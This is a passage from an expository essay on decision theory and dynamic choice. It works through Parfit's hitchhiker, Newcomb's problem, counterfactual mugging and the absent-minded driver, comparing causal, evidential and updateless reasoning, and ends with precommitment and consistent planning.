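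Promises can fail in the same way. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a motorist whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The motorist has no money to hand, but promises the only driver who comes by a great reward, to be paid once the motorist is home. The motorist cannot lie convincingly and never does anything they believe will be worse for them. Once home, they would be better off not paying, so they know they will not pay. The driver can tell, and the motorist spends the night in the desert.

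Parfit argues that the motorist cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get them home, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. The person in the toxin puzzle faces the same difficulty at midnight.

Parfit gave no figures, and only an uncomfortable night was at stake. Later writers raised the stakes and named the case Parfit's hitchhiker. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the hitchhiker is running out of water and will soon die, the driver is an expert at reading faces, and the price of the ride is $1,000 from a cash machine in town. If the hitchhiker values their life at $1,000,000, then being left in the desert is worth −$1,000,000, being rescued and paying −$1,000, and being rescued without paying $0. If the driver reads faces perfectly, nobody is rescued without paying, because the driver leaves behind anyone who would not pay.

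Being someone who would pay can be better even if the driver makes mistakes. Suppose the driver judges correctly 60% of the time, leaving behind some people who would have paid and rescuing some who will not. A hitchhiker who would pay can expect −400,600, and one who would not can expect −600,000. With these payoffs, being someone who would pay is better whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens this kind of judgment to judging people by reputation, and rightly says that this makes the case less exotic. But a hitchhiker who cares about their future reputation has an extra reason to pay, which the example has to exclude.

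Neither causal decision theory (CDT) nor evidential decision theory (EDT) gets the hitchhiker rescued. Once in town, a CDT agent reasons that nothing they do now can put them back in the desert, so paying would only cost them $1,000. An EDT agent can already see that they are in town, so paying would give them no further good news about being rescued. Both would refuse to pay, and both can foresee this in the desert. Arbital concludes that the driver leaves them both behind.

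Parfit concludes from his own version only that people who never act against their own interests can do worse, by their own standards, than they would with a different character. He argues that this does not refute the theory that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Under that theory, these people should become trustworthy if they can, because that would be better for them. It would then be rational for someone to become disposed to pay, but still irrational to make the payment.

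### Newcomb's problem

In the hitchhiker case, the driver's prediction matters because the driver acts on it. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced a more abstract case of this kind, which he called Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

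An EDT agent treats each choice as evidence about the prediction. If 99% is the chance of a correct prediction whichever choice the agent makes, the expected amounts are:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that an EDT agent would do the same with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

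A CDT agent evaluates each choice by what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If p is the agent's probability that the opaque box contains the million, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor probably expected this, so the agent probably leaves with $1,000.

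Suppose that, before the predictor makes her prediction, someone offers the CDT agent a binding commitment to take one box. The commitment would help cause the prediction, so the agent can expect 990,000 if it accepts. If it doesn't, it will take both boxes, the predictor will probably foresee this, and the agent can expect 11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would eagerly accept the offer. If utility is proportional to money, the agent would pay up to 979,000 for the commitment. Once the predictor has acted, the same agent would pay up to 1,000 for a release that she had not foreseen.

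The agent has learned nothing between these two moments. The boxes are still closed, the agent has known the rules from the beginning, and money is worth the same. The agent's decision could affect what went into the opaque box before the prediction, but not afterwards. For this reason Neal insists that participants have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. If they did all their thinking earlier, their thoughts might influence the prediction, and a CDT agent would no longer have the same reason to take both boxes.

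A choice can be correlated with things other than a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A CDT agent in that world smokes. It would also turn down a commitment not to smoke, because the commitment could not remove the lesion. The agent judges smoking best both in advance and at the time, so it does not reverse its decision. In both cases the choice is evidence about something it does not cause, but a CDT agent reverses only in Newcomb's problem, where an early commitment can affect the prediction.

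Newcomb's problem produces a reversal only if the prediction responds to what the agent decides. Neal argues that moderately accurate predictors could exist today and work by sorting people into groups, for example by education and medical history, and checking what members of each group usually choose. A predictor who looked only at such facts would not notice a commitment made the night before. A CDT agent would then have no reason to make one, and would favour taking both boxes throughout.

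An EDT agent takes one box in the standard problem and would have chosen the same in advance. This changes if both boxes are transparent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses a version in which the predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An EDT agent who sees the million no longer needs evidence about whether it is there, and takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so the agent can expect only about $11,000. A commitment to leave the $1,000 behind whenever the second box is full would raise the expected amount to $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that both CDT and EDT agents would accept this commitment if they could.

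The transparent case closely resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with seeing the million in place of arriving safely in town. It also gives an EDT agent a reason to avoid free information, just as the common-ratio gambler had a reason to avoid it. Before the prediction, an EDT agent who had to face either the transparent or the opaque version would pay up to 979,000 to keep the second box opaque.

### Counterfactual mugging

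In all the cases so far except Alice's, an agent who keeps to the plan probably gets the reward for it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent knows that the reward will never come. Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what people would do, tells someone that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails. It then asks them for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given them $10,000, but only if it had predicted that they would pay after tails.

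Once the coin has landed tails, paying brings nothing. Omega will not return, and the $10,000 belongs to a branch that is now closed. Considered before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected gain of

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950,

while a policy of refusing has an expected gain of 0. If the person had known about the game in advance, they could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 should they refuse Omega. In Nesov's story they have no such opportunity, because they first hear of the game after the coin has landed. They have therefore never actually made a plan, but someone who refuses is still inconsistent by the commitment test.

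LessWrong supposes that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and later simulating them. Someone might ask the agent at three different times to commit to paying or refusing. The table gives the expected gain from paying rather than refusing, assuming a perfectly accurate simulation.

| When the agent decides | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | +4,950: pays | +4,950: pays |
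| After the scan, before seeing the coin | −50: refuses | +4,950: pays |
| After seeing tails | −100: refuses | −100: refuses |

Before the scan, a CDT agent can cause the simulation to pay by deciding to pay, because Omega will copy whatever the agent has decided. After the scan, the decision can no longer affect the simulation. If the simulation would pay with probability q, the agent has an expected gain of 0.5 × q × $10,000 from the heads branch whatever they now decide. Deciding to pay only adds a 50% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $50. The CDT agent therefore reverses the decision after the scan without having learned anything, as in Newcomb's problem.

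An EDT agent still decides to pay after the scan, because that decision remains good evidence that the copy would pay, and so that $10,000 will follow if the coin lands heads. Once the agent sees tails, it knows that no money is coming, so the evidence loses its value and the agent decides not to pay. An updateless agent decides to pay at all three times.

These verdicts depend on two assumptions. The first is that the EDT agent believes its decision is strongly correlated with the simulation's. According to LessWrong, the story usually includes this assumption, but EDT does not require it. The second, about self-locating belief, is that the agent is certain it is the real person and not the simulated one.

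Dropping the second assumption can change the result. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads, and the simulated agent also hears that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears this might be the real one after tails or the simulated one after heads, and might consider the two equally likely. Paying costs $100 if they are the real agent, and causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000 if they are the simulated one. If the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, the expected gain from paying is again $4,950, and even a CDT agent pays.

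Neal makes the corresponding argument about Newcomb's problem. He thinks that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a system functions rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. A participant would therefore have to take seriously the possibility that they were the simulation, that the boxes had not yet been filled, and that their choice would determine the contents. Neal concludes that a CDT agent should then take one box, though he still thinks it right to take both when the predictor uses more ordinary methods. He accepts that some readers may feel the simulation breaks the rules of the original problem. It does remove the feature that produced the reversal, because participants no longer know that the prediction has already been made.

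Intuitions about paying Omega vary with the details. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people would say yes if Omega were a regular part of life and often asked such questions. He may be right, but repetition also gives people an ordinary reason to pay, because those who pay today may benefit tomorrow. Nesov rules this out by having Omega make the offer only once.

Readers of Nesov's post looked for more familiar examples. In one, a neighbour spends $100 on someone's behalf to buy one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and the neighbour asks for the $100 back. Many people would feel they owed it. But as other readers replied, neighbours have a continuing relationship to protect. It is also unclear whether the neighbour would have withheld the prize from someone unwilling to repay the $100, whereas Omega pays only people who would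 hand over the $100 if they lost.

Another reader questioned the calculation of 4,950, since there might be a second being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Let r be the probability of meeting this being instead of Omega. A policy of paying then has an expected gain of 4,950 × (1 − r), and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of 10,000 × r, so paying is better only if r is below about 0.33. The usual reply is that r should be very small because Omega has appeared and there is no sign of its rival. This is reasonable, but it uses the agent's observation of Omega's arrival to set the odds while leaving out the observation of how the coin fell. Anyone who recommends paying needs a reason for treating the two observations differently.

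### What the agent learns between planning and acting

The cases differ in whether the agent learns anything between the time when it would have made the commitment and the time to act.

| Case | What the agent has learned by the time it acts | Who reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Nothing | CDT agents |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | The million is there | CDT and EDT agents |
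| Toxin puzzle | Whether the million has arrived | CDT and EDT agents |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The driver has brought them to town | CDT and EDT agents |
| Deterrent threat | The threat has failed | CDT and EDT agents |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | CDT and EDT agents |

CDT and EDT agents reverse their decisions for different reasons. A CDT agent reverses as soon as its choice can no longer affect the prediction or the reward, regardless of any later news. An EDT agent reverses when it learns what its choice would have been evidence about. These changes happen at different times in counterfactual mugging, where the scan comes before the coin toss. They happen close together in the toxin puzzle, but an EDT agent who could not check their bank balance might still drink if drinking were good evidence that the money had arrived. Kavka's stipulation about earlier recipients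 removes that evidence.

It also matters whether the person has learned that the plan worked or that it failed. A hitchhiker who pays in town is alive because they are someone who pays, and if the driver predicts perfectly, everyone who would refuse is still in the desert. A person who pays Omega after tails is $100 poorer than one who refuses after tails, and gets nothing in return. Alice, if she hunts Bob down, also makes a sacrifice for a benefit she has failed to get. Someone could therefore consistently think that the hitchhiker should keep to the plan and that the other two should not. They would then have to explain why keeping to a plan is reasonable only when the plan has worked.

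## Forgetting where one is: the absent-minded driver

Forgetting can produce a reversal even when nobody rewards an intention or predicts a choice. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the standard case in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to the driver, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both exits cannot turn back and must spend the night in a motel, worth 1.

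```
bar ───── first exit ───── second exit ───── motel: 1
              │                 │
        bad area: 0          home: 4
```

The exits look alike, and the driver knows in the bar that when they reach one, they will not remember whether they have already passed the other. The two exits therefore form a single information set, so the driver cannot plan to pass the first and leave at the second.

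Piccione and Rubinstein use "absent-mindedness" only for cases like this, where one information set contains two points on the same path. Poor memory need not be the cause, since a driver might picture every junction perfectly and still fail to work out that this is the seventeenth. The mathematician John Isbell had suggested in 1957 that the agent could also be an organisation whose staff act at different times on the same simple instructions.

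Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. Leaving at every exit is worth 0 and continuing at every exit is worth 1, so the driver plans to continue. When they reach an exit, they think it is equally likely to be the first or the second, because they expect to pass both. Leaving now seems to be worth half of 0 plus half of 4, which is 2, while continuing is worth only 1. The driver now judges it best to leave, although their tastes have not changed and they have learned nothing unexpected.

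The new judgment is unstable too. A driver who would leave at any exit never gets past the first one, so this must be the first exit, and they should continue. But if they would continue, this may be the second exit, and they should leave. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles that seem reasonable. One is to keep to the best plan unless tastes or information change, and the other is to do whatever has the highest expected payoff given one's present beliefs.

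### Letting chance decide

The driver can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. With a fair coin, they leave at the first exit half of the time, get home a quarter of the time and reach the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. More generally, if they continue with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is to continue two-thirds of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

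Isbell proved that tossing coins along the way never beats the best fixed plan unless the agent is absent-minded. If an agent passes through an information set at most once, its expected payoff from tossing a coin there is an average of the payoffs from its possible acts, which cannot exceed the best of them. The absent-minded driver gains from tossing coins because the driver gets home only by acting differently at the two exits, and two separate tosses can land differently.

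Randomising does not remove the reversal. Let α be the driver's probability, on reaching an exit, that it is the first. If they now choose a p to use from here on, they can expect

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

where 4 − 3p is the value of being at the second exit. The best choice is p = (7α − 3)/6α, or p = 0 if that is negative. It equals the planned 2/3 only if α = 1, when the driver is sure that this is the first exit. But a driver who follows the plan for 300 trips will reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so 300 of the 500 exits they see are first exits. This makes α = 0.6 and the best p only 1/3. At the exit, switching to 1/3 appears to be worth 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 appears to be worth 1.6.

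A driver who acted on this calculation would continue with probability 1/3 at every exit and average 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 from the plan. The figure of 0.6 assumes that the driver used 2/3 at the first exit, but the same calculation would have led them to use 1/3 there as well. If the driver requires belief and choice to agree, so that α = 1/(1 + p), the only p they would not want to change on reconsidering is 4/9. That policy averages about 1.19, so a driver who avoids second thoughts in this way has to accept a lower average than the plan gives.

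### Choosing at one exit only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but they deny that there is any paradox. They object that the calculation with α lets a driver at one exit choose for the other exit too, when the driver can decide only what to do at the current exit.

Let q be the probability of continuing that the driver expects to use at the other exit, and p the probability they choose at this one. If this is the first exit, the choice is worth p(4 − 3q). If it is the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. The driver expects to see q second exits for every first exit, so the overall value is

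[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = [4q + p(4 − 6q)] / (1 + q).

Only the term p(4 − 6q) depends on the present choice. The driver should certainly continue if q is below 2/3 and certainly leave if q is above 2/3. But the driver knows they would reason the same way at the other exit, so p and q must be equal. The only value of p that both equals q and is optimal given q is 2/3. When q = 2/3, every p gives an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

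The expression 4 − 6q matches the slope of 4p − 3p² because both combine the same two effects. If the driver raises the chance of continuing very slightly at both exits, the value of the plan changes by the effect at the first exit plus the effect at the second. A driver who does not know which exit this is weighs the same effects, each according to how often it arises. At the best plan, the two effects cancel out. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test in any decision problem of this kind.

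The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) that a driver who is sure that q is 2/3 is indifferent between all their options. They should then expect to be equally indifferent at the other exit, so it is hard to see how they can be sure that they would use 2/3 there. Aumann and his co-authors can answer that the driver settled on 2/3 in the bar, the only place where an absent-minded person can coordinate two choices. This answer works for a driver who remembers the plan or can work it out again, but not for one who has to find a policy using only the reasoning available at an exit.

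Schwarz also claims, apparently mistakenly, that the approach fails if the first exit leads to another motel worth 1. In that case the payoff varies with p(3 − 6q), so q = 1/2 is stable, and it is also the best plan.

A more serious limitation is that the approach gives no stable answer to a driver who has no coin. On this approach, the driver should leave if they expect to continue at the other exit, and continue if they expect to leave there. Aumann, Hart and Perry did not find this case particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to several critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, argue that it shows the paradox in full strength, since a rational person need not have access to a randomising device. They seem right, because the driver without a coin has an obvious best plan in the bar, and the theory of what to do at an exit should be able to support it.

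The reply also questions whether a driver must treat a change of mind as a single event. If the same circumstances will recur, the driver might instead assume that they would make the same decision again. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions plausible and neither always correct. How much a person can settle in advance may also depend on what they can remember later. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an officer in the field cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to open fire. Similarly, someone who will forget the details of a situation may still remember a conclusion about what to do.

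### Rewriting the problem

The economist Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) that the mistake lies in the decision tree. In his view, an information set should never contain two points on the same path, and one can always describe a problem so that none does. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests. One of them, chosen at random, acts at the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both use the same policy, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3.

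However, the new problem is not quite the same as the old one, because it has another equilibrium in which one agent always continues and the other always leaves. Half of the time the agent who continues acts first and the driver gets home, so the average payoff is 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein add that hardly anyone in the driver's position would think of themselves as two independent people, each equally likely to act first.

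The problem also becomes more ordinary if absent-mindedness means failing to notice an exit. Suppose the driver may miss the first exit, the second, both or neither. A plan to leave at the first exit they notice gets them home only if they miss the first exit but notice the second, and takes them to the motel if they miss both. This plan is therefore worth four times the probability of missing only the first exit, plus the probability of missing both. The plan to continue is worth 1.

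When this driver notices an exit, they learn that they have not missed both. If they had missed both, they would have ended up at the motel under either plan, so ruling this out cannot change which plan is better. The reversal disappears, and the driver can update probabilities in the usual way. But this driver does not have the original driver's difficulty, because the original driver notices every exit and later forgets doing so.

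### Counting exits or counting routes

The probability of 0.6 came from counting how often the driver sees each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein describe another rule, in which the driver takes the probability of each complete route and divides it equally between the exits on that route. They say they have no firm view about which rule is right.

Philosophers have the same dispute about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and on waking she cannot remember whether she has woken before. Thirders count awakenings and give heads a probability of 1/3. Halfers say she knew she would wake either way, so heads still has a probability of 1/2.

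If the driver continues with probability 2/3, the two rules give these probabilities when they see an exit:

| Route | In the bar | Halfer at an exit | Thirder at an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad area (0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home (4) | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel (1) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Expected payoff | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.6 |

Every route passes at least one exit, so seeing one does not change a halfer's probabilities for the routes. Schwarz concludes that halfers face no paradox. If they also assume that they will make the same choice at both exits, the value of any policy is 4p − 3p² at an exit, the same as in the bar.

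This has a drawback for Schwarz's halfers. Suppose the driver is about to toss a fair coin and learns that this is the first exit. The rule Schwarz defends then requires a halfer to give the coin only a 1/3 chance of landing on "continue", even though it is fair and the driver has not tossed it yet. A thirder in the same position gives it 1/2.

Thirders have to explain a different oddity. In the bar they would accept 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the trip, but at the first exit they would refuse it, because the trip now seems to be worth 1.6. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information, and give a case where the change makes sense. A passenger's route has two junctions, and the car turns off at each one it reaches with probability 1/2. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the car passes both.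 A ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average, because it wins a quarter of the time. But buying a ticket at every junction the car reaches gains $5 per trip on average, because the passenger buys one ticket when the car turns off at the first junction and two when it goes further, which includes every trip that wins.

A thirder's probabilities are therefore a good guide to bets offered anew at every exit, but the driver's main payoff comes only once per trip. If thirders assume that they will make the same choice at both exits, they value a policy at (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). Schwarz calculates that this value peaks at about 1.67, when p ≈ 0.53. But a driver who uses 0.53 averages about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33 for the original plan. The formula gives double weight to trips on which the driver sees two exits, as though the driver received their payoff twice.

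One can defend 0.53 by arguing that the driver learns something at an exit. Divide the trip into two periods, and suppose the driver starts out thinking they are equally likely to be in either one, whichever route they are on. A driver who left at the first exit would spend the second period in the bad area. Seeing an exit rules out being there then, and ordinary updating gives the thirder's probabilities and a best p of 0.53. But the driver could foresee this update in the bar and would pay there to bind themselves to 2/3, so they still fail the commitment test.

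Another defence is that people with other beliefs can be exploited. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a person who is equally likely to be taken to a road with one stop or a road with two. At every stop, someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-stop road and loses $1 on the two-stop road. A halfer who considers each offer separately accepts it, but overall has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. A halfer who realises that they will accept at both stops or at neither counts the loss as $2 and declines.

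Beliefs about location cannot be judged apart from how the agent makes choices. As the LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma* notes, the driver's two decisions are correlated as in Newcomb's problem, though no predictor is involved and the correlation comes only from imperfect memory. CDT holds the choice at the other exit fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry do. EDT treats the choice here as evidence that the driver makes the same choice there. The probability of continuing that each combination supports is:

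| | Thirder beliefs | Halfer beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3 | about 0.74 |
| EDT | about 0.53 | 2/3 |

Thirder beliefs give extra weight to routes on which the driver reaches both exits. CDT offsets this because it evaluates only one of the driver's choices at a time. EDT evaluates both choices together, so it has to be paired with beliefs that count each route once. Pairing EDT with thirder beliefs counts the second exit too much, and pairing CDT with beliefs that count each route once counts it too little.

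*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out these pairings for decision problems in general. The best plan always passes the test for EDT with halfer beliefs, and any policy that passes this test also passes the one for CDT with thirder beliefs. The reverse does not hold. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can win 5 by going left and then right at two points it cannot tell apart, but it plans to take a third option worth nothing. Changing only one choice cannot win the 5, so a CDT agent sees no reason to change. An EDT agent sees that tossing a coin between left and right at both points would be worth 1.25 on average. Even an EDT agent can get stuck with an inferior plan if improving it would require changes at two different information sets.

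### Doing without a belief about location

Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they are unsure how to resolve the conflict at the exit. They doubt that decision theory can give a single answer until someone specifies how the driver reasons, what the driver remembers of the strategy and whether the driver can change it more than once.

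In their reply they offer a further test, in which the driver runs a computer program at each exit to work out the rational probability of continuing. The driver may then keep the program or replace it with one that will use some other fixed probability from then on. A rational driver should presumably keep a program that computes what is rational. Yet if it returns 2/3, and the driver assumes they kept it at any earlier exit, a replacement that uses 1/3 looks better. The driver has no reason to replace the program only if it returns 4/9. Aumann, Hart and Perry cannot object here that the driver controls only the present exit, because a replacement program also sets the probability at any later exit.

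The temptation still rests on the doubtful belief that the driver may have already passed an exit and kept the program. A driver who would replace it now would also have replaced it at the first exit. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern similarly suggests that someone who reconsiders a plan should assume that this is their first opportunity to do so, which makes α = 1 and leaves 2/3 as the best choice. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a driver who reconsiders and then confirms the plan may have done the same at an earlier exit, and so cannot rule out being at the second.

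A simpler procedure than any of these is for the driver to recall the best plan at each exit, or work it out again from 4p − 3p², and carry it out. The driver then doesn't need to assign a probability to being at the first exit. The procedure also gives an answer when the driver has no coin, and it never selects a plan worse than another available one. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy from its prior beliefs, generalises this procedure.

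A plan can already take account of anything that would help the driver tell which exit this is. If the second exit had a sign, the best plan would be to leave on seeing it. Without a sign, the driver's belief about their location depends on the policy they follow, so they cannot settle the belief first and then use it to choose the policy. This is a good reason to think that the driver does not need the belief to choose. It does not fully answer someone who has formed the belief anyway and finds that another act now has a higher expected payoff.

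### Recovering the plan in Newcomb's problem

If a participant in Newcomb's problem might be a simulation, as Neal suggests, they are similarly uncertain about where they are. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this suggestion extends. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one that looks best by EDT's standards before the problem begins, and "anthropics" means reasoning about one's own location.

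Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time. She might achieve this by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the opaque box at random, and if tails, she simulates the participant and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A thirder then has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. For a CDT agent who cares about the real participant's money, taking one box gains 1/3 × $1,000,000 and loses 2/3 × $1,000, an advantage of about $332,667. A halfer has only a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, but also does better by taking one box.

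Other kinds of dependence need more elaborate simulations. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to cooperate. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, makes her decision twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she herself cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

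F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Six Dorotheas would then be simulated and one would be real, so a thirder Dorothea would believe she had a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. With these beliefs, CDT allows three policies: never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. Evaluated in advance, they have values of about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. The third is the best policy available and the second is the worst.

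Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs always make the best policy acceptable to CDT if the behaviour of the predictor or twin varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If the behaviour varies continuously but not smoothly, they can approximate the problem with simulations as closely as they like. If it jumps, as when a predictor fills the box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is above some threshold, there may be no reasonable beliefs that make the best policy acceptable to CDT.

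CDT therefore permits an agent with these beliefs to follow the best plan, but the agent may settle on a much worse one, as Dorothea's case shows. The agent must also take seriously the possibility that it is a simulation, even if the predictor uses a method other than simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does. Someone who does not already find this plausible could fairly complain that they are choosing the agent's beliefs to suit the desired action.

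### Finding good plans by computer

Finding the driver's best plan takes one line of calculus, but larger problems can be very hard. The value of a plan is always a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde, Oesterheld and their co-authors also show how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem with forgetting. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty remains even when the agent has only one information set and never makes more than a few choices.

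Policies that satisfy CDT with thirder beliefs are easier to look for. No small change in their probabilities improves the plan to a first approximation, so a computer can search for them by repeatedly making small improvements. Even this search is probably slow in the worst case. Tewolde and his co-authors prove that, for a large class of problems that includes the absent-minded driver, the search is as hard as any problem in a family called continuous local search.

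*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first set of benchmarks for such problems and tests several algorithms on 61 of them. Some of the problems involve AI systems that cannot tell whether they are acting in a simulated test or in the real world. Others involve systems that must forget private information, such as the health records of people found unsuitable as blood donors. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees a best plan if it finishes, finished only on tiny problems.

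The researchers then compared methods that look only for policies acceptable to CDT. The usual method, projected gradient descent, adjusts the probabilities in the direction that increases expected utility, by an amount that depends on a step size the user chooses. Regret matching needs no step size. It keeps a running total for each act of how much better that act would have done than the current mixture, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. Regret matching was consistently faster, often by several orders of magnitude, and the policies it found were at least as good. They were not necessarily the best policies, because the search can stop at any policy that CDT accepts.

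## Binding oneself in advance and planning around one's later choices

An agent that expects to abandon its plan can act on that expectation while it still favours the plan. The sleeper can put the alarm clock across the room, which changes the later choice, or set it for eight and settle for a plan the sleeper will follow. Which is better depends on the devices available and their drawbacks.

### Ropes, penalties and drugs

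The most drastic precommitment removes an option altogether. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens sing but fears that their song will lure him into danger. He has his companions tie him to the mast and tells them to keep him there if he tries to get free. When he hears the song, he will still want to go to the Sirens, but he won't be able to because his companions control the rope and will follow his earlier instructions rather than his later ones. The drawback is that he also can't respond to an emergency, such as a fire on the ship.

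A milder device leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever the time comes to save. She might join a scheme at work that starts in a month, puts part of her pay into a fund, charges a large penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. The delays help because neither joining nor leaving changes what she can spend that day. If she hates breaking promises, she could instead promise a worried friend that she will save.

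A penalty must be large enough to deter the agent at the moment of temptation. In the earlier example, the hyperbolic discounter can have 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 12, but on day 10 values the larger reward at only 50. A penalty for taking the 100 must therefore exceed 50 if the agent pays it immediately. If payment is due on day 12, the penalty must exceed 150, because the agent discounts later penalties as steeply as later rewards.

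A person can also change how they will reason. In a case from Parfit, a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. The police are about 15 minutes away, but the man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he complies, so that nobody can describe the getaway car. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. This works only if the robber can see that the man is irrational and is himself rational enough to respond to it. The drug must also wear off before the man does something worse than opening the safe.

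The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a gentler way to change one's reasoning, by letting one act stand for others. After ten comfortable weeks, the self-torturer might see one more step as standing for every later step, and refuse it for that reason. This needs no outside help, but it works only if the association holds even when the self-torturer thinks that a single step makes almost no difference.

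Kavka's contract in the toxin puzzle excludes added penalties for not drinking and changes in how the person reasons. Arranging for someone to pour the toxin down one's throat would remove the option not to drink, but it would not be enough to earn the reward, because a person can expect to swallow something without intending to drink it. Kavka needed the exclusions because an ordinary reason to drink would make the intention easy to form. The case would then no longer show whether a reward for intending to do something can be a reason to do it.

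### Working backwards from the last choice

If no device is available, a sophisticated chooser has to find the best plan that they will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning. It has four steps:

1. Go to the last choice in the tree and predict what the agent will do there, using the preferences it will have at that point.
2. Delete every plan that requires it to do something else there.
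3. Move back to the previous choice and predict what the agent will choose from the plans that remain, again using its preferences at that point. Delete the others.
4. Repeat this until the first choice, and adopt the plan that looks best from there.

When the agent's preferences change along the way, the best plan may be among those it deletes.

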